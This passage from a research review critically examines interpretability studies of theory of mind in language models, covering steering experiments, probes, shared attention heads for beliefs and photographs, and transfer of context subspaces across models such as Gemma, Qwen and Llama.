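Another way to look for shared social machinery is to improve a model's answers and see what else changes inside it. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Google's Gemma 3 4B towards correct answers on BigToM. Its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. They concluded that the model succeeds through emotional understanding rather than analytical reasoning.

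Their evidence comes from 45 linear probes for mental activities such as perceiving an emotion, questioning an assumption or generating a hypothesis. To train them, they had Gemma write 700 short first-person stories about each activity. They then counted in how many of the 11 layers from 10 to 20 each probe detected its activity. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions did so in an average of 1.73 more layers, and the probe for questioning did so in 1.24 fewer. (The abstract gives different figures, 2.23 and 0.78.)

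The improvement is hard to interpret. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and the steered model still scored below that. Before steering, the model evidently preferred the wrong answer, which in these stories matches reality rather than the character's belief. Weakening that preference would raise the score towards 50% even if the model became no better at tracking beliefs. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the number of correct answers rose by only 142, so another 75 must have changed from right to wrong.

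The evaluation included only false beliefs, so a push towards always naming the original state would look like an improvement. This happened in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where steering made DeepSeek attribute more false beliefs. The steering direction also came from BigToM stories, and Chulo and Joshi do not state that they kept those stories separate from the test questions.

Even if the improvement is real, emotion may not have caused it. The steering changed many activations at once, and the probes may respond to words that often appear in emotional stories. Hypothesis generation, which is not an emotional process, increased almost as much as emotion perception. To test whether emotion was the cause, researchers could steer along the emotional directions alone, or block those directions during the original steering and check whether the improvement disappears. The current results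 don't support any one of the three hypotheses over the others.

### Claims about a model's own mind

People apply theory of mind to themselves as well as to others, so the same machinery might affect both how a language model reasons about other minds and what it claims about its own. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether the two change together. They compared three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with versions in which they had counteracted the effects of safety training.

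The altered models were more likely to attribute consciousness, sentience and other mental qualities to themselves. They also attributed more of a mind to other things, with ratings rising by 2.3 points for chatbots and 1.6 for animals on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

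Kim and colleagues then compared directions in the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after instruction training, which included safety training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and negative for opposing vectors. The similarity between the directions for safety and for attributing minds to non-human things fell by 0.167, while that between the directions for safety and theory of mind hardly changed (+0.001).

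This is evidence against a very broad social model that uses the same representations to decide what has a mind and to infer what someone believes. It does not distinguish a narrower social model from dedicated components or general machinery. The researchers also did not show that they could change theory of mind without changing the claims about minds. A small effect on theory of mind remains possible, because the score on one test dropped by 4.2 points, which was close to statistically significant.

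### The same heads for a belief and a photograph

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, makes the most direct comparison of beliefs with photographs. Sahin gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched prompts that varied a person's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. In other prompts, a photograph replaced the belief. By intervening on the model's attention heads, Sahin found two groups of heads with different functions.

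Attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether the initial representation still matched the world. They influenced the answer both when that representation was a person's belief and when it was a photograph, which suggests that they are not dedicated to reasoning about minds. A separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the word for the answer.

This favours general machinery and counts against the idea that the model had merely memorised familiar false-belief stories. But the study covers only one model, and sharing some heads doesn't mean that the model processes beliefs and photographs in the same way throughout. Other components could still be specific to minds, such as those that infer what a person has seen. The model doesn't need to make that inference for a photograph if the text states what is in the picture.

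### Portraits, memories and the future

The companion paper by Steele and colleagues on mental spaces covers nine kinds of context, including paintings, films, dreams, beliefs, the past and possibilities. A subspace trained on one kind of context also controlled others. Because a past state can differ from the present one even if nobody represents it, the paper tests for a more general mechanism than one for representations alone.

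The researchers measured transfer much as in the belief study, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace. If a subspace changed 100% of the answers in its own context and 83% in another, and a random subspace changed 37%, transfer would be (83 − 37)/(100 − 37) = 0.73, which is the average they found for Qwen2.5-3B. They had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. The averages for Pythia and Falcon also passed, but Falcon's passed narrowly, and its transfer fell below 0.7 in at least one of three runs.

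A subspace trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not among the original nine contexts. It changed 81 to 90% of the answers in the three models, compared with 27 to 33% for random subspaces. Beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts, although they should have if the models had a separate mechanism for minds.

The sharing is incomplete. When the researchers computed one direction for each context, a single shared component accounted for only about 40% of the variation. Subspaces trained on paintings also transferred less well than the others. Part of the transfer may come from a common way of representing colours, because a swap can carry over a colour as well as information about the context. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* found that the value subspace worked for both belief and reality, while the selectors for the two were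 largely separate. The two papers' findings are consistent if the models separate reality from other contexts more sharply than they separate beliefs from portraits or memories.

Changing the colour that a model reports does not necessarily change what it infers from that colour. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change who receives the object. The table shows how often each swap changed each answer in Qwen2.5-3B.

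| Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% |

After the first swap, the model reported the new colour but still gave the object to the person who should receive objects of the old colour. The separation was weaker in Falcon, where swapping the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Pythia could not apply the rule well enough for a useful test.

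These texts contained no beliefs, but the same separation could apply to Sally's story. A model might use a general mechanism to report where she thinks the marble is, and different components to predict where she will look. Most of these interventions test only the reported belief, so they would miss any machinery specific to predicting what people do.
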